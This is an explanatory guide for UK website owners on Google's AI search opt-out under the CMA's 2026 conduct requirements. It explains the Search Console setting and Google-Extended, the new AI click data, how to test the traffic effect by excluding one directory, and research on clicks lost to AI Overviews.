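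Some exception of this kind is probably unavoidable, because rankings change for many reasons and Google could not easily prove that a particular fall had nothing to do with an opt-out. But a site owner can't easily prove that the opt-out caused the fall, since the evidence of Google's purpose is in its code and internal documents, which the CMA can demand. The site owner can usually see only that its traffic has fallen.

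Publishers may also be able to rely on paragraph 3, which requires the controls to be effective. Under the notes, Google must not take "any actions or omissions" that would frustrate their effectiveness, and this wording does not require intent. The CMA found nosnippet inadequate because it reduced publishers' traffic, not because Google had designed it as a punishment. By the same reasoning, a new control that regularly caused large falls in ranking would not be effective, even if Google never intended them. The CMA does not make this argument explicitly, and it would be harder to make about a small loss or a single site.

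### What the fair ranking requirement adds

On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed another conduct requirement on Google, due to come into force on 17 December. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank its ordinary, unpaid results using objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Under the CMA's notice, Google must not take into account whether a publisher has opted out of AI search features or of any Google service outside Search.

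This rule applies whatever Google's motive. Its engineers might find that sites that opt out tend to have more paywalls, and that searchers are slightly more satisfied when the ranking systems move these sites down. Google could then argue that it was moving them down to improve the results, not to punish them, and that paragraph 9 allowed this. The fair ranking requirement would still forbid Google to rank sites lower because they had opted out.

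| What Google does to a site that opts out | Paragraph 9 | Fair ranking requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks it lower in the UK as a punishment | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ranks it lower abroad as a punishment | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Removes its snippets in the UK because it opted out | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Treats the opt-out as a sign of lower quality in the UK | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
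| Ranks it lower because a model has learned less about it | Accepted if unintended | Probably allowed |

The new requirement probably doesn't fix the weakness in the last row, because a system that ranks a page badly for lack of information has not taken the opt-out itself into account.

The fair ranking requirement covers how Google presents ordinary results as well as how it ranks them, so it restores much of the protection that the CMA removed from the January draft. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* confirm that results in Top Stories and Discover are included, which is important for news publishers.

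The requirement also applies to the ranking of web results inside AI search features, where paragraph 9 offers little protection. If the gardening site uses Google-Extended but stays in AI Overviews, Google must not rank its links lower there for withholding content from Gemini.

Some respondents wanted the CMA to ban Google from favouring publishers that license content to it for AI. The CMA thought the requirement already covered this, since Google may not take commercial agreements into account. Google can therefore pay a publisher to remain in AI answers, but it can't offer a better position in the ordinary results as part of the deal.

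Google told the CMA that it already ranked results only on relevance and quality, and that the regulator had found no evidence of unfairness. If so, the rule should be little burden to it. Google also won an exemption for pre-launch tests that involve only a small part of UK search traffic.

Google must also give 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can act on, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. This should help owners of opted-out sites judge whether a fall in traffic coincided with a wider update. The new feedback process will be less useful to them because it deals with harm to UK markets, not complaints solely about one site's position relative to another.

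Neither requirement stops an AI Overview from appearing above the ordinary results. A site that opts out is still listed below the overview but can no longer be linked in it.

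## How Google's opt-out control works and how to set it

Google responded to the grounding part of the order with a setting in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. The setting controls whether Google may link to a site in its AI search features and ground answers in the site's pages. It covers AI Mode and AI Overviews, including those in the Discover feed, and Google expects to add more features as Search develops. Owners still opt out of AI training separately, through Google-Extended in robots.txt.

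### Changing the setting

The setting applies to a property, which is a site or part of a site registered in Search Console. An owner who has never used Search Console must register the site and prove that they control it before they can opt out. A domain property, such as example.com, covers every subdomain and both the http and https versions of each address, so it is the safer choice for opting out a whole site. Its owner proves control by adding a record to the domain's DNS settings. A URL-prefix property, such as https://example.com/recipes/, covers only the addresses that begin with that prefix.

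According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the setting, the procedure is short:

1. Open the property in Search Console.
2. Go to Settings, then "Search generative AI".
3. Choose to include the site's links and content, exclude them, or inherit the choice from a parent property.

Google says "owners" can change the setting. Owners can give other people more limited access to Search Console, but Google does not specify on the help page whether those people can change it too. An agency or consultant without owner status may have to ask the client to do it.

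All properties are included by default, and any property with a parent inherits its parent's setting by default. If nobody changes these settings, a site stays in AI answers. In its guide to AI features, Google now tells owners that a site "must be included" in Search Console to be eligible for them. This describes the default setting, so owners don't need to opt in. The guide doesn't explain how Google treats sites that nobody has registered. Google presumably counts them as included, since otherwise a large part of the web would have dropped out of AI answers.

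When an owner excludes a property, Google stops linking to it in AI search features and stops using its pages as input for the answers, so the property gets no impressions or visits from those features. Google says it doesn't use this choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. It may still use the pages to run Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages.

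Google gives two estimates of how long exclusion takes. It says the process "generally takes a few days", but it also expects to exclude content within one to two days of the control going live, with some content taking longer because of caching. A link that still appears after three days is therefore no reason to suspect a fault, though one that still appears after two weeks probably is. Google doesn't estimate how long content takes to return after an owner opts back in, which matters to anyone who plans to opt out temporarily as an experiment.

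Only small changes have been reported since Google released the control worldwide at the end of August. In early October, Google began to notify the owner of a top-level domain property when a property beneath it overrides the top-level setting (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*). On 2 December, the day before most of the order came into force, Google removed its older guide to AI features and added a section on controls to the newer one (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*). Neither change affects the three options or how they pass down a site.

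### How a setting passes down a site

A property that inherits takes its setting from the closest parent with a manual setting. If no parent has one, it follows the top-level domain property. For example, a publisher might want only its recipes to appear in AI answers, because recipe readers often click through. It can exclude example.com, include the recipes directory and leave its other properties unchanged.

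| Property | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | Exclude | Excluded |
| https://example.com/recipes/ | Include | Included |
| https://example.com/recipes/archive/ | Inherit | Included, because the recipes directory is its closest configured parent |
| https://example.com/news/ | Inherit | Excluded, following example.com |
| https://www.example.com/recipes/ | Inherit | Excluded, following example.com |

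The archive stays included even though the site as a whole is excluded. If the publisher later sets the recipes directory back to inherit, both the directory and the archive will be excluded from AI answers. To keep the archive included regardless of the settings above it, the publisher has to set the archive itself to include. The publisher does not need to register the archive just to make it follow the recipes directory, because a setting applies to everything beneath a property unless a child property overrides it.

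The last row of the table is the most likely to cause mistakes. A URL-prefix property is a parent only of addresses that share its exact beginning, including "https" and "www". In Google's examples, https://example.com/business/ is not a parent of http://example.com/business/cats/ or of https://www.example.com/business/cats/. If a publisher's pages are at the "www" address but it includes the recipes directory without "www", the setting will save correctly but the recipes won't return to AI answers. The reverse mistake is worse, because excluding only https://example.com/ leaves every page at www.example.com in AI answers.

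### Whole sites, directories and single pages

Site owners can apply the control to part of a site, according to Google's help page. The page gives examples of URL-prefix properties for directories and says the owner of a child property can change the setting "for the specific child property and its subpages". Some trade coverage gave the impression that the control is all or nothing. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* said that what Google launched in June "covers entire domains".

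An owner can therefore exclude a domain, a subdomain or a directory today. To withhold only its recipes, the publisher in our example would leave example.com included and set https://example.com/recipes/ to exclude.

None of Google's examples is a single article, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide page-level control. Until then, the smallest unit a site can opt out is a folder, so a newspaper that keeps free and subscriber-only articles in the same folder can't opt out only one group. It could move the subscriber articles to their own folder, but that would change their addresses and require redirecting every old link, which is a lot of work to gain three months. For a few pages, such as an article that AI answers keep getting wrong, the owner can use nosnippet now if they accept a search listing without a text snippet until page-level control arrives.

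### Which tool does what

The older controls still work alongside the new one. Google's documentation has listed them together since 21 October (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc*).

| Tool | Where to set it | Narrowest target | AI answers in Search | Training and Gemini | Ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out control | Search Console | Directory | Keeps content out | No effect | Unchanged |
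| Google-Extended | robots.txt | One address | No effect | Refuses training and grounding together | Unchanged |
| nosnippet | Page code or HTTP header | Page | Keeps content out | Not meant for this | Loses its descriptive text |
| data-nosnippet | Page code | Passage | Limits use of the passage | Not meant for this | Snippet omits the passage |
| max-snippet | Page code or HTTP header | Page | Limits how much text Google can use | Not meant for this | Shorter snippet |
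| noindex | Page code or HTTP header | Page | Keeps content out | Not a training control | Disappears |

Nosnippet, max-snippet and noindex are robots meta tags, which are short instructions in a page's code. The X-Robots-Tag HTTP header carries the same instructions for files that can't contain these tags, such as PDFs. Data-nosnippet is an attribute that an owner adds to part of a page. A shop could use it to withhold a paragraph of expert advice while leaving the product description available.

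The opt-out control works through Search Console, whereas Google doesn't see a new tag until it fetches the page again. In an older guide that is no longer available, Google warned that recrawling could take from several days to several months, depending on how often its systems decide the page needs refreshing. The guide advised owners to use Search Console's URL Inspection tool to see the code Googlebot had received, and to request a new crawl if necessary. That advice is still useful to anyone relying on nosnippet.

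A page can appear in an AI answer only if it is eligible for a snippet and its property is included, so either control is enough to keep it out. A site that adopted nosnippet to avoid AI Overviews can now get its snippets back by excluding its property, waiting until its links have gone from AI answers, and only then removing the tags. If it removes the tags first, its pages may appear in AI answers before the exclusion takes effect. Snippets will return gradually, as Google crawls each page again.

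Most owners will need only the opt-out control and Google-Extended.

| Aim | Opt-out control | Google-Extended | What Google may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of AI answers in Search only | Exclude | Leave allowed | Train its models on the site and ground Gemini's answers in it |
| Out of AI training only | Include | Disallow | Use the site in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not to ground Gemini |
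| Out of both | Exclude | Disallow | List the site in ordinary results, with snippets |

An owner who wants to leave every AI answer, including Gemini's, needs the last row.

### Google-Extended and the training of search models

To refuse training for a whole site, the owner adds two lines to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The name in the first line matters because the same rule under "Googlebot" would stop Google from crawling the site for Search at all. To withhold only part of a site, the owner replaces the slash with a path, such as /recipes/. Google's example blocks the directory /archive/ but exempts one item inside it, so a rule can apply to a single address. This is still a clumsy way to control individual pages, because the owner has to list each one in a single file.

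A robots.txt file also covers only the host it sits on. If a publisher excludes example.com in Search Console, the exclusion covers blog.example.com too, but the publisher still needs to add a Google-Extended rule to the blog's own robots.txt.

Google generally keeps a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a new rule may take a day to register, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). The site owner won't see the change in the server logs, because Google-Extended is not a crawler and Googlebot still fetches the same pages. The rule only controls what Google's other systems may do with the copies of those pages.

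Google has not made clear whether Google-Extended now covers the fine-tuning of search models. Its help page for the opt-out control directs site owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit training of "the models used to generate responses in Search generative AI features". The page does not mention fine-tuning, but the CMA counts fine-tuning as training, so the statement includes it in the order's terms. The statement is also broader than the assurance Google gave the CMA, which covered only models used exclusively for AI answers. However, Google says only that owners can "limit" training, which is weaker than saying they can prevent it.

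Google's technical documentation is out of date. Rijo reported in September that it still described Google-Extended as a control for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, and did not list the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation has no entry up to 24 November that adds them. Google last announced a rewording of the description in April 2025, more than a year before the order.

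Most likely, Google-Extended now covers search models and Google neglected to update the page that defines it, though Google may also have been waiting for 3 December. Either way, a site owner who wants to refuse fine-tuning should block Google-Extended, the only control Google offers for that purpose. But the owner cannot confirm from outside that the block applies to search models.

Another way of refusing training is on its way. On 30 October Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared robots.txt instruction, which an Anthropic engineer had drafted for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives the wording of the first line; a site that wanted to refuse training everywhere would write:

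```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Google intends to support this in early 2027. Until then, Google will ignore the lines, and a site that wants to opt out of AI training still needs the Google-Extended rule.

*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google plans to treat the shared instruction as a block on Google-Extended unless robots.txt names Google-Extended explicitly. If a site uses the instruction to refuse training by every company, Google will therefore also stop using the site to ground Gemini's answers. The owner can prevent that by adding a rule that allows Google-Extended, but this would let Google train on the site again.

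### Why a site may still appear after opting out

If links to a site still appear in AI answers after a week or two, the owner should first check which pages they lead to. If they all lead to one directory or subdomain, that suggests a child property is overriding the exclusion. Google describes no way for a domain's owner to lock the setting, so anyone who owns a property further down can reverse it for their part of the site. In a large organisation, that might be another department or a former contractor whose access nobody removed. The notification Google added in October helps, but only owners of the top-level domain property receive it. Anyone who manages the site through a URL-prefix property has to check the properties beneath it one by one.

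Links scattered across the whole site point to a different cause. In the first few days it is probably caching, and the links should become rarer as Google's systems update. If they persist beyond that, the owner should check whether the exclusion covers the right version of the address.

A few test searches can't reliably show whether the opt-out is working, because Google does not always show an AI answer and may cite different pages from one search to the next. The Search Console report on AI search features is a better check, and impressions there should fall to zero. But an impression means that a link was shown, as Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains, so the count would miss any page Google used to write or check an answer without linking to it.

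An AI answer may also resemble an excluded page without linking to it, because content from other sites will remain available and, Google warns, "may appear similar to yours". Suppose the gardening site opts out, and an AI Overview then repeats its advice on pouring boiling water over weeds. If the answer links to a magazine that republished the article, the control is working as Google designed it, and the owner has to raise the matter with the magazine. The owner may have no grounds for complaint if the link is to an unrelated site, since many gardeners give the same advice.

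Distinctive wording with no link to any copy is harder to explain. Google might have drawn on a copy it did not cite, or the model might have learned the wording in training, which the opt-out control doesn't affect. Google could also have breached the opt-out. The owner can't tell which happened from the answer alone, but should keep a dated screenshot with the exact query, because the answer may change.

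The control also does not override a business's decision to take part in services such as Google Ads or Merchant Center, through which retailers send Google their product data. According to Google, AI answers can include product listings and information about local businesses, and Merchant Center feeds can help products appear in them. If the gardening site sells grass seed through Merchant Center, the seed may still appear in AI answers after the site's articles stop appearing. Its YouTube videos would presumably stay too, because they are on another company's domain and outside its property.

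### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

News publishers face a less predictable side effect. Google has begun to place its Top Stories carousel, a row of links to recent news articles, inside some AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reported in August 2026 that NewzDash, which tracks how news sites perform in search, put the UK rate at 17.46%. NewzDash did not publish a sample size or collection dates, so the second decimal place means little. Kyle Sutton, who leads search strategy at The Washington Post, said the embedded carousel seemed to be becoming more common, but described this as anecdotal.

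NewzDash also found that the embedded and ordinary carousels did not appear together, so a publisher shut out of the embedded one would have no other Top Stories box to appear in for that search. This could be a considerable loss for a newspaper, which may depend on the carousel to bring readers to a breaking story.

John Shehata of NewzDash thinks the opt-out "will likely remove publishers from Top Stories inside AI Overviews". Google had not confirmed this when Search Engine Journal covered the finding. His reading fits the help page, where Google says links to excluded sites won't appear in AI search features and makes no exception for carousels.

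It is unclear whether the order allows this. Google could argue that anything inside an AI Overview is part of it, so a publisher that opts out of AI Overviews has chosen to leave the carousel too. A publisher could answer that Top Stories is an ordinary search feature that Google has merely moved, and that losing it is a penalty for opting out. The publisher's argument seems stronger where the embedded carousel replaces one that would otherwise have appeared on its own, because the publisher then loses a place it had before AI Overviews existed.

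While this remains unsettled, a news site can limit its risk by first excluding a single directory, such as its sports section, and checking whether those articles still appear in the embedded carousels.

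## Measuring what AI answers bring a site

Excluding a single directory is also a good way to test how the opt-out affects a site's traffic. But the owner first needs to know how many visits AI answers bring, and Google did not release that figure until 1 December 2026, two days before most of the order came into force. As of 6 December, Search Console shows clicks and click-through rates for AI search features, and Google labels UK clicks from those features.

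### Impressions without clicks

On 3 June, the day of the order, Google launched two "generative AI performance reports" in Search Console. One covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the other covered AI features in Discover. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), both showed impressions by page, country and date, and the Search report also showed them by device. The owner of our gardening site could see how often links to her lawn pages appeared on phones in the UK in a given week. She could not see what people had searched for or whether anyone had clicked. Search Console's main performance report already included the AI figures, but mixed them in with everything else.

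Only some sites had the new reports at first. Google made them available to all websites on 31 August, according to *Search Console AI Report* (Satish M, 2026). A very small site may still not see them, because they appear only "if there's sufficient data to display", according to Google's John Mueller, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

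An impression here means a link shown. The chart at the top of the report counts impressions by property, while the table of pages counts them by page. If an AI Overview links to the gardening site's articles on weeds and on moss, Google adds one impression to the chart but one to each page in the table, so the table's total can be higher than the chart's. In AI Mode, a follow-up question counts as a new query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions*. One person in a long conversation can therefore produce several impressions. A rise in impressions may mean that more people are seeing the site, that conversations are getting longer or that Google is showing AI answers more often.

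Impressions alone give almost no indication of how much traffic a site would lose by opting out. Suppose the gardening site had 100,000 AI impressions in a month. It would have received 500 visits from AI answers at a click-through rate of 0.5%, or 4,000 at 4%, and the June reports would have looked the same either way.

The number of clicks from AI answers is a much better guide to the traffic a site would lose by opting out, but it doesn't equal that loss. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, calls these clicks the traffic "exposed" by an opt-out. Some people who now click a link in an AI answer would find the same site in the ordinary results below it. The count also leaves out readers who now stop at the AI answer but might visit the site if the answer no longer drew on it.

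### What paragraph 7 requires, and what exists now

Paragraph 7 requires engagement figures, and the CMA expects them to be good enough for a publisher to make an informed decision about opting out. The CMA's notes list what the figures should include.

| What the CMA expects | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Impressions | In Search Console since June for some sites and since 31 August for all |
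| Clicks | In Search Console since 1 December, worldwide |
| Click-through rate | In Search Console since 1 December, worldwide |
| An easy way to identify clicks from AI search features | A label in the web address for clicks in the UK |
| Figures separate from the rest of Search | Separate reports, with AI Overviews and AI Mode combined |
| A commonly accessible platform | Search Console |

Google waited until close to the deadline to release click figures for its AI answers. A month before the deadline, it had nothing to announce when Search Engine Journal asked about more AI data, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*. The order covers only AI answers shown to people in the UK, but Google released the figures to sites everywhere.

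Google now nominally provides every item on the list, but its definition of an impression may be too narrow. The CMA describes impressions as data on the display of a publisher's content in an AI feature, and says this "should include" data on where Google credits the publisher. Google counts only links, so its report omits any content it displays without one. It is also unclear whether Google's minimum amount of data is compatible with a duty owed to every publisher, including those with small websites.

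Google is adding query groups and a figure for AI impression share, neither of which the CMA asked for. Query groups sort searches into topics so that site owners can see roughly what people were looking for when their site appeared. Google said it can't show individual queries without breaching its privacy standards, because so many are unique (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Neither feature was available yet on 1 December (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*).

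With the release, Google claimed that 50% of sites that get daily impressions in AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The other half do no better or do worse. Site owners have reason to treat the claim carefully, because it gives every site equal weight, so a village garden centre counts as much as a national newspaper. The rate for Search overall also includes listings far down the page, which few people click.

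The first outside checks disagree. Southern (2026) reports, in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, that the click-through rate from AI features across ten sites was less than half the rate from web search. Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, also found a lower rate in AI features on most of the sites he looked at. But Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, found a higher rate for most of his marketing agency's small-business clients. Perhaps people looking for a local business have more reason to click than people who want a fact from a news story. None of these samples is random, but site owners can now look up their own rates in a few minutes.

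### The missing data and what publishers asked for

For six months, site owners had the opt-out but not the figures needed to judge it, a problem that Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, covered repeatedly. In July, Southern (2026) noted in *Google's AI Search Data Is Growing, But The Gaps Remain* that Google's data lacked clicks and individual queries. Shelby (2026) added in *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here's How To Read Them* that impressions don't show why Google used a page or whether its appearance mattered to anyone. The criticism was fair because, when Google extended the opt-out worldwide at the end of August, owners had to choose without knowing how many visits were at stake. Google was not breaking the order, because paragraph 7 did not yet apply.

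In their responses to the January draft, publishers asked most often for separate figures for each AI feature. The BBC, the Financial Times, the News Media Association and the travel companies Skyscanner and Trainline were among those who wanted them. Supporters argued that people use AI Overviews and AI Mode differently, that the two send different numbers of visitors to other sites, and that separate figures would let a publisher adapt its content or commercial plans to each.

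They had other requests too:

- The News Media Association and the News Media Alliance wanted query context, such as which kinds of search tend to produce an AI answer that uses publishers' work.
- The BBC, DMG Media and the Publishers Association wanted records of how often Google crawls their pages and for what purpose. One trade association said this would help publishers police their intellectual property, and others thought it would help them negotiate licences.
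- The European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group wanted to compare the effect of AI features on traffic with that of traditional search.
- The European Publishers Council, Trainline and the News Media Association wanted measures of click quality, such as how deeply visitors engage with a site and how many go on to buy or subscribe.

Google argued for combined figures for much the same reason that it opposed separate switches. It told the CMA that people move between AI Overviews and AI Mode during the same query, so splitting the clicks would misrepresent what they do. Google also said that separate figures would be more volatile than combined ones and harder for publishers to compare over time. The CMA redacted the cause of this volatility.

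The CMA did not require separate figures, query context or crawling records. It said only that the data it had already proposed would let publishers use the controls effectively. This is reasonable for the decision to opt out, because a site has one switch for all AI search features and so the total is what matters. But the CMA had also declined to require a switch for each feature, and without separate figures publishers will find it hard to show that they need separate switches.

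Google's point about volatility is weaker. It is a good reason to provide a combined total, but not to withhold the rest, because publishers could smooth out daily swings by adding up several weeks of data, and Google could publish both sets of figures.

Google said that most publishers could already judge click quality with Search Console and their own analytics. The CMA disagreed and decided that Google must show whether a visit came from an AI search feature or from elsewhere in Search. It did not require Google to produce its own quality scores. Google had objected that doing so would mean disclosing its methods when its competitors would not have to. The CMA's better reason for not requiring scores was that publishers would trust their own measurements more.

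That distrust has some basis. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* defines a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly go back to the results, and reports that Google sends slightly more of them than a year earlier. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has said that some of the visits lost to AI Overviews were "bounce clicks" by people who would have left almost at once. Search Engine Journal noted that she gave no supporting data. The value of a short visit may also vary by site, from nothing to a good deal, as when someone finds the right quantity of grass seed in five seconds and then leaves.

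### Recognising a visit from an AI answer

Before the label existed, a site's own analytics could not do what Google said they could. SearchPilot's *how does ai traffic show up in analytics* explains why. Analytics tools identify the source of a visit mainly from the referrer, which is information the browser passes on about the page the visitor came from. A click in an AI Overview had the same referrer as a click on an ordinary Google result. Most clicks in AI Mode had no referrer, so they looked as if the visitor had typed in the address.

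Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Testing Appending URL Tracking Parameters To Links In AI Overviews* that people noticed Google testing extra text at the end of AI Overview link addresses in early October. By 4 December, text of this kind, called a URL parameter, was marking UK clicks from both AI Overviews and AI Mode. A site owner can filter her analytics for the parameter and compare these visitors with those from ordinary search on whatever measure matters to her. The gardening site's owner might compare how many in each group buy grass seed.

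The label stays in the address when a reader copies the link. If somebody clicks through from an AI Overview and posts the link on Facebook, everyone who follows it arrives with the label, although none came from Google. *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* (Southern, 2026) therefore recommends checking the referrer as well.

But a strict check would exclude many real visits from AI answers if AI Mode still removes the referrer from most clicks, so a range is safer. Suppose the gardening site records 1,000 labelled visits in a month, of which 600 have Google as their referrer, 250 have no referrer and 150 come from social media or webmail. The 150 are shared links, while the 250 could be AI Mode clicks or links opened from a messaging app. AI answers probably brought the site between 600 and 850 of the visits. To compare this with Search Console, the owner has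 to filter the AI report to the UK, since it counts clicks worldwide.

### Estimating the effect on one site

The new figures don't show the owner what her traffic would be if she opted out. She can estimate it by recording a baseline, finding out which parts of the site depend on AI answers, and then opting one of those parts out.

Before changing anything, a site owner should save at least eight full weeks of figures from the AI report and the main performance report as a baseline. Wilson-Beales found that the AI figures are not yet in the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect data, so the owner has to export them by hand. The tables stop at 1,000 rows, so a large site may need to export one directory at a time. The owner should also leave out the latest days, which Google marks with a dotted line because the numbers may still change. According to Evolv Agency's *Google's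 New Search Console AI Reporting*, the data starts on 18 May 2026, so nobody can compare a month with the same month a year earlier until summer 2027.

**Types of page.** An average for the whole site can hide large differences. These invented figures cover eight weeks on the gardening site:

| Type of page | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI click-through rate | All clicks from Search | AI share of clicks |
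|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to guides | 120,000 | 1,200 | 1.0% | 24,000 | 5% |
| Plant profiles | 60,000 | 300 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 3% |
| Product reviews | 20,000 | 800 | 4.0% | 8,000 | 10% |

The reviews have a tenth of the AI impressions but more than a third of the AI clicks. If they also earn commission on sales, they are the last pages the owner should exclude. The plant profiles appear in AI answers three times as often as the reviews but get few clicks.

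This table works for Search but not for Discover. Google's help pages don't make clear whether the main Discover totals include the AI figures, and Wilson-Beales advises against adding the AI figures to those totals or subtracting them.

**Queries with and without AI answers.** The owner can then compare searches that show an AI answer with searches that don't, using ones where her pages rank about equally well. Search Console doesn't identify which queries show an AI answer, so she has to run each search herself several times. She should ignore odd entries that no person typed, because Mohanadasan (2026), in *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console*, found text from tracking bots and AI agents in the query list.

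She should also record the page's ordinary rank by hand instead of relying on Search Console's average position. That figure uses the topmost link to the site, and Taylor (2026) points out in *Google's 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers* that every link in an AI Overview counts as position one. A page that ranks sixth but also appears in the overview would therefore count as first, and its click-through rate would look very low for that position.

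Suppose a site owner finds two sets of queries for which her pages rank third or fourth, each with 10,000 impressions. The set without AI answers brings 700 clicks and the set with them brings 400. She would not gain 300 clicks by opting out, because Google would still show an AI answer based on other sites. AI answers may not cause the whole gap either, since Google may show them mostly for simple questions that lead to fewer clicks anyway. The comparison is mainly useful for finding which subjects are most affected, and so which directory is worth testing.

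**Excluding one directory.** The owner chooses two directories of how-to guides, one on lawns and one on flower borders, whose traffic has risen and fallen together. She excludes the lawn guides, chosen by coin toss. She ignores the first two weeks, while the change takes effect in Google's systems, and then counts clicks for another eight.

| | Lawns (excluded) | Borders (left in) |
|---|---|---|
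| All clicks from Search, eight weeks before | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Of these, clicks from AI answers | 600 | 400 |
| All clicks from Search, eight weeks after | 9,180 | 7,600 |

The opt-out caused only part of the lawn pages' loss of 820 clicks. Clicks on the border pages, whose setting did not change, fell by 5%. If the lawn pages had followed the same trend, they would have had 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500 clicks. The estimated effect of opting out is therefore 9,180 − 9,500 = −320 clicks, a loss of about 3.4%.

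Without the opt-out, AI answers would have brought the section about 570 clicks (600 × 0.95). It lost only 320, so it seems to have recovered 250 of the 570, or 44%, through ordinary results.

These numbers are too small to be conclusive. Even if clicks varied only by chance, the 95% range would run from a loss of about 700 clicks to a gain of about 80. A site with ten times the traffic and the same percentages could be fairly sure that it had lost between 2% and 5%. For a small site, the share of clicks that come from AI answers is probably more useful than a test. On the lawn pages that share is 6%, and opting out should not reduce their clicks by much more than that unless it also affects their ordinary listings.

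News sites can't rely on this upper limit, because Google doesn't specify whether the AI report counts clicks on a Top Stories carousel inside an AI Overview. If it leaves them out, the number of clicks at stake may be higher than the report shows.

### What can distort the test

Anything that affects one directory more than the other will distort the result. The most obvious risk now is a core update, a broad change to Google's ranking systems. One finished in November and Google has announced another for December, according to *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026). An owner starting a test now should wait until the December update is complete before recording her baseline.

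Seasons can also skew the test, especially for a gardening site. If interest in lawns picks up in March and interest in borders in April, a test that ends in March will make the opt-out look better than it is. The owner can check last year's ordinary search clicks to see whether the two subjects follow the same seasonal pattern.

The two directories should also not compete for the same searches. If Google replaces links to the lawn pages in its AI answers with links to the border pages, the border pages gain clicks because of the test, and the loss on the lawn pages looks larger than it is. During the test, Google may also change how often it shows AI answers. Wilson-Beales found that AI impressions rose between two periods on every site he checked, while click-through rates fell on most of them. Such a change does little harm to the comparison if it affects both directories equally, but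 the owner can only partly check this because the excluded directory no longer has any AI impressions.

While the test runs, she should not redesign either section, change its prices or block Google-Extended. If the result looks important, she can include the lawn pages again and exclude the border pages instead. If the loss moves to the border pages, the opt-out is the likely cause.

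## Deciding whether to opt out

A test on one directory takes about 18 weeks, including the baseline, so it helps to know what result to expect. Good evidence now shows that AI Overviews take away a large share of websites' clicks. But a site that opts out usually doesn't get those clicks back, because Google can still show an AI answer based on other sites. Most sites will probably lose traffic by opting out. The sites most likely to benefit are those that Google would struggle to replace and those whose owners care about something more than visits.

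### How many clicks AI Overviews cost

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the United States. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users and observed their searches through a browser extension for two weeks in January and February. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For 374, it removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode.

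Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one. They differed a good deal in how often they clicked through to other websites:

| Type of search | Clicks per search, Google unchanged | Clicks per search, overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
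| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The top row shows a drop of 38%. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June and now put the drop at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. The count includes clicks on links inside the overview, so the drop already accounts for any visits from them. The bottom row checks the method, because the extension had nothing to remove from those searches. The small difference between the groups there could easily be chance.

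More than 80% of the overviews were at the top of the page, and these account for almost the whole effect. The highest-ranked ordinary result was affected most, getting 0.12 clicks per search when an overview sat above it and 0.23 when the extension removed the overview. Overviews lower down made no difference, but Google doesn't position them at random. It may put them lower for searches where people would have clicked anyway.

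A site's total search traffic should fall by less than 38%, because many searches have no overview. In the experiment, about 42% of searches triggered an overview, and clicks across all searches were about 19% lower with overviews than without.

The participants were Americans on desktop computers who took paid surveys, so the figures may not apply to British people on phones. The figures are also averages across all kinds of websites, from newspapers to shops. People in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search, but this figure is even less reliable because many of them removed the extension or found a way around it. Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

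The Pew Research Center had found a very similar drop without an experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different searches. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the overview on 1%. Together these make 9%, which is 40% lower than the 15% of visits on which people clicked a result when there was no overview.

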